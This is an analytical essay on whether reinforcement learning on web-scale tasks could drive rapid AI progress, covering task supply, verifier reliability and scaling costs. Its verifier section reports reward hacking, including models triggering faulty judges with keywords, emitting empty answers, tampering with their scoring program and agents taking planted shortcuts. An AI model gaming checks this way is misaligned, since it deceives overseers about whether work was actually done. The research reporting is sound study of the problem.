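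The training text for RLP included web pages. RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9. After both models went through the same further training, RLP's lead over continued pretraining shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound with this further training, but their own figures suggest otherwise.

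In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model predict a whole sentence, and a judging model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real continuation. A different wording such as "magnitude" would now be acceptable, but the judging model can be wrong. In a second version, the model fills in a missing sentence from the text on both sides of it. A model with four billion parameters improved from 31.3 to 39.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Part of the training material was selected mathematics questions, so the gains don't all come from raw web text.

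These methods can supply a very large number of tasks, since the public web contains trillions of positions to predict. But the argument for a takeoff also depends on what the tasks train, and each of these consists of some reasoning and one guess. The model never takes an action, sees what happens and corrects a mistake, which is most of what an AI researcher does. These methods seem more like a better form of pretraining than a supply of practice at real work.

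### Tasks on live websites

Websites are the obvious place for a model to practice taking actions, and the idea predates modern language models. World of Bits, a 2017 project by researchers at OpenAI and Stanford, trained agents to use a keyboard and mouse on about a hundred toy web pages and on recorded copies of a few real sites. People had to write or collect the tasks, which kept the number of tasks small.

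Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, replaced those people with language models. They took the million most prominent sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the address of each one. The model had to write a task of at most 20 words, or reply "N/A" if the site was harmful, required an account or wasn't meant for human visitors. It rejected 85% of the sites, leaving about 150,000 with one task each. The process took 14 hours on 16 graphics chips.

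The model wrote these tasks from the sites' addresses alone. When people tried its tasks on 100 sites, 75% were possible, so perhaps a quarter of the 150,000 are not. A human volunteer given the same information did worse, with 54% of tasks possible. Even the hand-picked examples of good tasks shown to the model contain mistakes. In one stretch of the list, the tasks are shifted by one place, so the site for TED talks is paired with finding ocean temperature data, and the US ocean agency's site with finding a dataset on consumer behaviour.

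An agent, again based on Llama 3.1 70B, then attempted every task. A judging model assigned full confidence of success to 16.7% of the attempts. Trabucco and colleagues kept only the successes with at least three actions and no server errors, blocks or captchas (puzzles that sites use to keep out bots). That left 7,463 attempts from the original million sites.

They used most of these attempts as examples for other agents to imitate, so this was not yet reinforcement learning. On 500 attempts they had held back, agents trained on a mixture of human and machine-made examples chose the right action about two and a half times as often as agents trained only on human examples. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the same procedure produced both the machine-made examples and the test. On two established benchmarks, the machine-made examples helped when human ones were scarce and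 made little difference otherwise.

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, did use reinforcement learning. They combined ten existing sets of web tasks, including one from Trabucco and colleagues, and expanded them to 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. One of these sites is royalcanin.pl, the Polish site of a pet food company, and its task shows how the process works:

1. The task is to find the recommended daily amount of food for an adult British Shorthair cat over 12 months old, with a target weight of 5 kg and moderate activity.
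2. GPT-4o turns this into a checklist with two groups of facts. Four facts describe the cat, and one is the recommended amount. Five facts in total make it a task of medium difficulty.
3. The agent sees screenshots of the site and clicks, types and scrolls until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. In the most successful training run, a medium task had a limit of 20 steps.
4. GPT-4o picks out the relevant screenshots and checks every fact. The reward is 1 if all five are satisfied and 0 otherwise.
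5. Training uses only the successful attempts and ignores the failures.

Bai and colleagues also generate easier tasks by dropping groups of facts from the checklist, as long as at least one group with three or more facts remains. Under this rule, the Royal Canin task yields one easier task, which keeps only the facts that describe the cat and leaves out the amount of food, the main point of the original task. Some of the 292,092 tasks may therefore be of little use.

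The training still worked. On 1,167 test tasks, each from a site that never appeared in training, the success rate of an open model with eight billion parameters rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, succeeded on 29.8% of a sample of these tasks. The variety of sites mattered, as the best success rate fell from 34.5% to 31.0% when Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas. But a stricter limit on the number of steps raised the rate from 38.2% to 42.9%, a larger gain than any change to the mix of tasks produced.

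### Rebuilding existing software

Software has an advantage over most websites as a source of training tasks, because a finished program can serve as the answer key. Barnett and colleagues' forecast of a "GPT-3 moment" relies on this approach, which they call replication training. The developer gives the model a detailed specification of an existing program and has it write a new one that behaves identically. The verifier runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

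Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as ones that implement obscure encryption methods, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. To copy an encryption tool of 10,000 lines, a model would have to follow long instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes and keep working well on a task that might take a person months. In mid-2025, when they made this proposal, models were bad at these things. Exact copying is rare in ordinary programming, as they admit, but companies do it when they move an old system to a new programming language.

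This approach is probably the most promising of the five for producing many long tasks. An encryption tool gives the same output every time, so the comparison is exact, and a program can generate as many test inputs as the developer wants. Games and websites are harder, since two versions can differ in many small ways that don't matter. A model may also reproduce original code it memorized in pretraining. And because the model is given a specification, it gets no practice at deciding what is worth building.

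### Specialists, and the AI agents that now help them

For office work there is usually no finished answer to copy, so laboratories pay people to create environments. These people build working imitations of programs such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, which they can then combine. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gives the example of a programming task in which a request for a change arrives on the imitation Slack halfway through. It estimates that a copied website costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 500 sites would cost $10 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

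The total spending is much larger. Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, written for Epoch AI's newsletter, cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment companies. They found that mathematics and programming tasks came first, but much of the growth was now in business tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees worried most about models finding ways to cheat the grader and about maintaining quality as the number of task builders grows.

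Investors kept putting money into the industry in 2026. In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, partly from people inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The same month, Mercor bought Deeptune, a smaller environment company (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In October, Labelbox announced that it had raised over $100 million (Labelbox, 2026), and the start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

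The most informative case may be Halluminate, which sells finance environments to four leading US laboratories. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company has nine employees and says its sales are running at a mid-eight-figure annual rate, or roughly $50 million. That is over $5 million per employee, so either a small team can now produce environments very quickly or laboratories will pay a great deal for good ones. The second explanation would not fit well with the idea that useful tasks are almost unlimited.

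Developers have an economic reason to pay for quality. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of a single task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving $50 on a task makes little sense if training on it costs $2,400. However, Mechanize sells environments, and $15 per million tokens looks like a price for customers. A laboratory's own costs should be lower. According to Mechanize staff, laboratories have often bought cheaper environments in very large quantities and spent more per task on their tests.

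AI agents now also help build the environments. Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, creates environments from its customers' requests. Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* explains how the company writes a marking scheme for each task. Nine models each attempt the task twice. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then reads all 18 attempts, checks disputed facts on the live site and writes the scheme. If repeated marking of the same attempt gives different results, the agent rewrites the unclear item, up to three times.

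This is a big improvement on writing tasks from a web address. It also partly answers the objection that a model can't mark work it couldn't do itself. The best models complete fewer than 10% of these tasks perfectly, but an agent that compares 18 attempts can often tell which one found the right answer and which mistakes recur. People still set the initial standard. Browser Use's staff labelled 900 tasks by hand, with reasons, and an AI agent used those labels to develop the instructions for an automatic filter. The filter agreed with the staff on 81% of examples it had never seen.

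### How near to unlimited?

Browser Use's account also contains the best available test of whether the supply of tasks is "near-unlimited", because it starts from real user requests. The company had several hundred million of these, and merging near-duplicates left about ten million. In a sample of those, about 13% were suitable for training. The rest were too easy, too vague, impossible, or harmful to repeat, such as making a purchase. About 93% of the suitable tasks passed a check for personal data, and a little over 40% of those proved both possible and hard enough.

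Multiplying these figures gives a usable share of about 5% of the distinct tasks, or roughly 480,000 out of ten million. Browser Use drops another fifth after writing the marking schemes, leaving about 390,000. So a company with hundreds of millions of real requests might get about one good task per thousand. Browser Use is describing a product it sells, and a stricter or looser standard would change the result. But even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be a small fraction of the raw supply.

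Whether 390,000 tasks is a lot depends on how long each one takes. The table compares some of the collections with the 6,000 years' worth of tasks that Barnett and colleagues estimated for a training run as large as a leading model's pretraining. The times per task are guesses, and the two largest collections are extrapolations.

| Collection | Tasks | Assumed time per task | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
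| Cen and colleagues, as built | 1.2 million | 1 minute | 2.3 years |
| The same method on 3 billion documents | 3.6 billion | 1 minute | 6,800 years |
| Bai and colleagues | 292,092 | 5 minutes | 2.8 years |
| Yue, applied to all ten million requests | 390,000 | 30 minutes | 22 years |

Only the quiz questions reach 6,000 years, and that takes billions of questions like the ones about Alterna Bank. The web tasks fall short by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Rebuilding software looks better on this measure because a single task can take months. If the average program took a person 160 hours to write, about 330,000 programs would be enough. That seems achievable, though each program would still need a specification and reliable tests. Developers could also use fewer tasks by having the model attempt each one more times, but nobody outside the laboratories seems to know when extra attempts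 stop helping.

Large collections also tend to be less varied than their size suggests. In WebGym, 20 websites account for about half of all tasks, and about 80% of the tasks are easy. Only about 3%, or some 9,000, are hard, which WebGym defines as having a checklist of seven or more facts. When Bai and colleagues favoured the harder tasks, the model trained on the same ones repeatedly, and its performance on new sites began to decline after about 36,000 to 42,000 attempts. They had run short of varied hard tasks, even though they had used only a fraction of the whole collection by then.

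Models also outgrow their tasks quickly. According to Yue, models now pass over 90% of the tasks in browser sets that separated good models from bad ones a year earlier. One response is to generate new tasks that the model can only just do. WebRL, a 2024 method from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, takes tasks that the model has just failed, has a language model write variations on them, and keeps those that look neither too easy nor too hard. On copies of a handful of websites, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 5% to 42%. Among methods for web tasks, WebRL is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's constantly improving opponent. But the variations stay close to the original tasks, and Bai and colleagues consider the resulting set limited in both variety and difficulty.

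Better models also help by making some tasks that looked impossible usable, even as easy tasks drop out. Browser Use took tasks that its usual test model had failed on every attempt and gave them to a stronger model, which completed about a third of them.

Live websites have two further problems. The first is that they change. A shop sells out of a product, a timetable expires, or a redesign moves the button the agent had learned to click. The same actions can then lead to a different result, and the stored answer may be wrong. Browser Use found that tasks most often became impossible because they had gone out of date. It now excludes tasks whose answers depend on future events or change very quickly, and records the date it checked each fact. Web tasks therefore need maintenance, unlike mathematics problems, which can last indefinitely.

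The other problem is that websites block agents. To a website, the many attempts during training look like a flood of automated visits from the same few computers. Such visits use up capacity meant for customers, distort the site's statistics and bring in no money. Bai and colleagues found that sites blocked their agent more often as training went on, and they had to keep a list of sites to avoid. Trabucco and colleagues limited themselves to one task per site and ten actions per attempt, partly to avoid being a nuisance, and argued against training on live sites while agents are still unreliable. They also ruled out any task that would change something on a site, such as posting a comment or opening an account, which excludes a large part of what people do online.

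Copies of websites avoid both problems, since they stay the same and never block anyone. But at $20,000 each, copying all the sites in WebGym would cost about $2.6 billion. AI agents may well cut that price sharply, as they already have for writing tasks and marking schemes.

The premise therefore looks fairly plausible in the weaker form that the argument needs, but false if it means that the internet is a stock of ready-made tasks. Software probably provides enough material to train several more generations of models. For longer tasks in other fields, the supply depends on how fast people and AI agents can build environments, and especially on how well they can write verifiers.

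## Judging the answers, and how reward goes wrong

Training teaches the intended skill only if the verifier usually rewards the right attempts. Some verifiers are programs that almost never accept a wrong answer, but most web tasks need verifiers that are language models, which accept many wrong answers.

### Kinds of verifier

Proof checkers are the most reliable way to judge answers. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But if someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, a model can still earn the reward by proving the wrong statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks of formal proofs.

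Program tests are also exact, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. When researchers gave a well-known programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a set of real software repairs, an attacker with several tries found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

An answer key works well for mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with a stored one. According to Gupta and Joshi, when such programs accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. For example, a crude checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers. On general science questions, the programs reject about half of the correct answers.

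Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, developers can write a scoring guide, or rubric, and have a language model decide whether an attempt meets each criterion. The simplest option is to show a model the task and the attempt and ask for an overall judgement. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on attempts at web tasks that experts had also marked. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the attempts it passed were failures. Hand-written rules did better on this measure, at 16%, but they recognised only 56% of the real successes.

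Programs have an advantage over model judges even when both use the same criteria. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people marked 120 attempts at computer tasks. Using the same checklist, a program agreed with them on 113 attempts and a model judge on 95. The program could read the exact state of the software, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence such as screenshots.

On somebody else's live website, a developer usually can't read that state. Stored answers are rare too. Bai and colleagues give two examples of task collections that have them, and these supplied only about 0.5% of the tasks used to build WebGym. A request to compare two pairs of headphones may not have a single right answer. For these reasons, most web tasks are scored with a rubric or an overall judgement.

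Judging is easier when the judge model has an answer key. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a small judge model with the key matched human judgments on 48 of 50 web answers. But it passed only seven of the 50, and one of those seven was wrong.

### Why an accurate judge can reward mostly failures

When most attempts fail, even a small error rate on failures produces many undeserved rewards. Trabucco and colleagues reported that their best judge was right 82.6% of the time. As an illustration, suppose that it makes mistakes equally often on successes and failures, and that 10% of attempts really succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts:

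- 100 succeed, and the judge passes about 83 of them.
- 900 fail, and the judge wrongly passes about 157 of them.

The judge therefore rewards about 240 attempts, and only 35% of these are real successes. If *a* is the judge's accuracy and *s* is the true success rate, the share is *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)). With *a* fixed at 82.6%, it rises quickly with the success rate:

| Attempts that really succeed | Rewarded attempts that are real successes |
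|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 93% |

So the reward is least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that developers most need as models improve.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, but real judges' mistakes follow patterns. Suppose a judge tends to pass answers that end with a confident summary. Attempts with such a summary then score better on average, so training makes these summaries more common, whether or not they are true, and the judge makes more mistakes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

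Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect deliberately. They added specific faults to a correct verifier and used it to train small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one run, the verifier also rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output. It got 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct verifier.

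When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sensible working and reached 64.3%. Learning then stalled because almost every attempt earned the reward. Random mistakes by the verifier mostly just slowed training. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well, because a rare mistake can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

Similar failures happen with faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that readily gave high scores based on an answer's opening words. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

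Reward hacking can also be much harder to notice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against a rubric. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models marked the answers again. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied, all three stronger models rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. A typical mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

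With a stronger judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. When the three models used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, they chose the new answers on 86% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78%. The new answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, probably because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong.

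Exact programs don't prevent reward hacking either if they check the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the program checked only whether their answer gave the right labels. Models trained this way sometimes listed each example's label instead of finding the rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

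*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model could edit the program that scored it. One small model learned to tamper with the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Developers can usually prevent this by denying the model access to the scoring program. The result also depends on the model, since only two of eight models learned to cheat in a similar experiment in the survey.

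Finished models also take shortcuts in machine-learning work, which matters more for a takeoff than medical answers do. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents three machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. The agents took a shortcut in 57% of runs, with rates ranging from 21% to 76%. The study only tested the agents and didn't train them, so it doesn't show where the habit came from. But if developers rewarded such runs in training, they would reinforce the habit.

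There is still no evidence from training on long web tasks about how a verifier's errors affect the model. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for such tasks, but no training experiments. WebGym's results don't show the effect either, because Bai and colleagues seem to have scored the test tasks with the same kind of GPT-4o judge that supplied the rewards. Some of the improvement they reported may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy the judge.

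### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a better judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for web tasks. It writes the rubric before it is given the agent's attempt, so what the agent did can't influence the criteria. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them.

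This judge passed 1% of failed attempts in a set marked by Microsoft's staff and 8% in a set marked by outside annotators. An older judge, WebVoyager, passed 45% and 60%. The new judge also missed about a third of the real successes. If one attempt in ten succeeds, these figures imply that 88% of the new judge's rewards would be deserved on the first set and 49% on the second, so the difference between passing 1% and 8% of failures is much more important than it looks. About 15% of WebVoyager's rewards would be deserved.

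Simply giving WebVoyager a newer model, GPT-5.2, helped less. On the staff-marked set, it wrongly passed 10% of failures, down from 45%, but wrongly rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%. Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent try to design a judge. Without the human expert's instructions, it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. Starting from the expert's best version, it found further improvements. These results lend some support to the idea that AI can build verifiers quickly, although people still supplied the most important design ideas.

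Another remedy is to check claims against the live web. Yue explains that when Browser Use's judge saw one attempt at a time, an agent might wrongly but confidently report that a page had seven listings, and the judge could write that into the rubric as a fact. Later agents with the right number would then lose marks. To prevent this, Browser Use now compares many attempts and looks up disputed facts. Two rounds of rewriting unclear criteria also removed 84% of the cases in which repeated marking of the same attempt gave a different result. The marking became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, and Yue reports no training results.

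Stricter rubrics reduce undeserved rewards but also miss some successes. One WebGym task is to find which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. An agent listed the groups but gave only general reasons. GPT-4o passed the answer when given only the task, but failed it when given a rubric with a separate entry for the reasons. A human marker also failed it.

When GPT-4o judged 80 attempts, rubrics made its passes more reliable but also led it to reject more good attempts. Bai and colleagues say that over-strict rubrics slightly slow learning, though their table of results has no experiment that isolates this effect. They consider the trade-off worthwhile, which makes sense because their method ignores failed attempts. Rejecting a success only wastes that attempt, while passing a failure gives the model a bad example to imitate.

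Adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the example with a 10% success rate, if three judges with 82.6% accuracy made independent mistakes and all three had to pass an attempt, 92% of rewards would be deserved. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. They found no tests of methods for combining such judges during reinforcement learning.

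There is better evidence for filtering. Trabucco and colleagues kept only the attempts that their judge, a Llama model, passed with full confidence. When the judge was fully confident in a pass or a fail, it was right 93.1% of the time, and 87% of its passes were real successes. Those figures imply that it passed about 4% of failures. If 10% of attempts succeeded, about 72% of its rewards would go to real successes, compared with 35% in the illustration.

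Developers can also filter out or repair bad verifiers. In one case in the survey, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved passes. In another, researchers retrained a judge to reject the tricks that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found tricks that worked on the retrained judges up to 31% of the time.

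However, a judge's measured accuracy may not carry over to new tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of software projects. On the full set, it agreed on only 52%.

### Learning from noisy rewards

The best reply to these concerns is that a model can still learn from rewards that are wrong quite often. In the illustration, the judge passes 82.6% of successes and 17.4% of failures, so a success is almost five times as likely to earn a reward. If the model imitates only rewarded attempts, 35% of its examples are successes, compared with 10% of all its attempts, so it should still improve. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many attempts when training subtracts the average reward.

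*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, using the quantity

*J* = 1 − (share of failures passed) − (share of successes rejected)

If *J* is above zero, random mistakes mainly make learning slower. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In the illustration, *J* is about 0.65, well above zero, so the model should learn.

Several experiments support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They reversed every test result in a random 20% of the groups of attempts. The model finished within about one percentage point of one trained on correct results, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost three points. Performance dropped substantially when they reversed 40%. Real flaws in tests can be harmless too. In *When the Reward Suite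 Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

Results with model judges are less reassuring. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. They ran each of these experiments once. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The 82.6% judge would be just above the harmful range. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a positive *J* isn't enough when mistakes follow a pattern.

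Some of the evidence that noisy rewards work is also weaker than it looks. In one experiment, random rewards improved a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data, since the model could often complete the text of a problem from its first 60%. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems.

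The argument for a takeoff also depends on judges improving along with the models they grade. One judge in the survey, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and developers can also use stronger judges. But if models' mistakes become more convincing faster than judges get better at spotting them, more training on web tasks could increase the reward without making the models more skilled.

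## How much capability more reinforcement learning buys

Even with a perfect verifier, a model learns only a little from each attempt, because a pass or a fail contains very little information. Whether capability keeps rising depends on how these small signals add up as developers spend more on training, and on whether they produce new abilities or only make the model use its existing ones more reliably.

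### The signal from a group of attempts

A widely used training method, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, adds a step to the calculation in the bug-fixing example. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

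In that example, two of the eight attempts passed, so the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Dividing by it changes the value for each success from +0.75 to about +1.73, and for each failure from −0.25 to about −0.58. A single success in eight would get about +2.65, so a success counts for more when it is rare. The model still learns nothing from groups with identical rewards.

The exact form of the division seems to matter little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got similar results whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by that of the whole training batch, or not at all. Choosing the right tasks helped more. The model reached a higher final level of performance when they left out groups with identical rewards, and also when they permanently dropped any task it already solved at least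 90% of the time.

### The information in a pass or a fail

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the result of one attempt gives it at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits,

however long the attempt was. In pretraining, by contrast, the model finds out which token really came next. If it had given that token probability *p*, it receives −log₂ *p* bits, so the most surprising tokens are the most informative.

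| Probability *p* | Bits from a pass/fail result, at most | Bits from a pretraining token | Groups of eight attempts with any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 0.8% |

Reinforcement learning is therefore least informative on tasks the model can hardly do. In an essay for Oxford AIGI, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a token of ordinary text offers up to about 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits later, when the model already predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, attempts at hard reasoning problems in early 2025 took more than 10,000 tokens, so the model got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a millionth of a bit.

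Ord calls these upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information that pretraining offers, and much of it is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Reinforcement learning would also provide more than one bit per attempt if it gave partial credit. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning still works well for building deep skill in a narrow area, but produces fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger pretrained model.

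The information limit makes the speed of reinforcement learning puzzling. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, reports that models often improve a lot within ten training steps. Khatri and colleagues usually used 768 attempts per step in their experiments. At that batch size, ten steps provide at most 7,680 bits, less than a kilobyte.

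The post's explanation is that all of those bits concern success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches is unrelated to it. As evidence, it points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. This explanation seems incomplete, because both methods make every token of a successful attempt more likely. But reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, which cancels out the effect on whatever successes and failures have in common.

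Both sides agree that a model must already be capable before reinforcement learning begins. A few thousand bits of well-targeted information can adjust a model that nearly has a skill, but they can't teach it a language. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in models with eight billion parameters, the simplest kind of two-step reasoning without writing out the steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. Adding such basic skills afterwards took about as much training as pretraining itself, so pretraining has to provide them. To prepare a model for reinforcement learning, developers often add an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks to come.

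### Longer training runs

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of how performance grows with reinforcement learning. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics chip). Most experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 of them held back for testing. The share of test problems solved, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

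*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent, *R*₀ is the starting level and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

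The paper's best method had a ceiling of about 61%, and a *B* of about 2 in the medium-length runs. At that value, a developer who has reached half of the possible gain reaches 80% of it by doubling the total compute and 94% by quadrupling it, which leaves little to gain from more compute.

The ceiling applies to one model practising on one fixed set of problems, which it repeated as compute increased, so it doesn't settle whether capability can keep rising. The curve may have flattened because the method reached its limit or because the model had learned all it could from those problems. A steady supply of new tasks would help only in the second case. Some flattening is also inevitable when the measure can't exceed 100%. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller one used. Allowing longer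 attempts also raised the ceiling, although progress was slower at first.

Shorter runs can't show whether a curve is flattening. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted the results with both an S-curve and a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics, but less so for programming and planning.

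The returns from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Models that were better at predicting human games ended up better at the puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

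Shen and colleagues used these results to estimate the best way to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget and the best model size grew, with most of the budget still best spent on pretraining. The experiments used very small models playing a game with exact rewards, so the percentages may not carry over to a leading laboratory.

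### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord's other argument is about money. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the other showed the effect of more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer a question). Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This roughly matches a later OpenAI chart that included o3, the successor to o1, where the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

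He then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier research suggests that getting the same benefit from inference would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning compute would have to grow by the square of that factor, or about a million times.

Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. In October 2025, Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that cheap growth would probably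 end after one more tenfold increase. In the November version, he allowed for a hundredfold increase.

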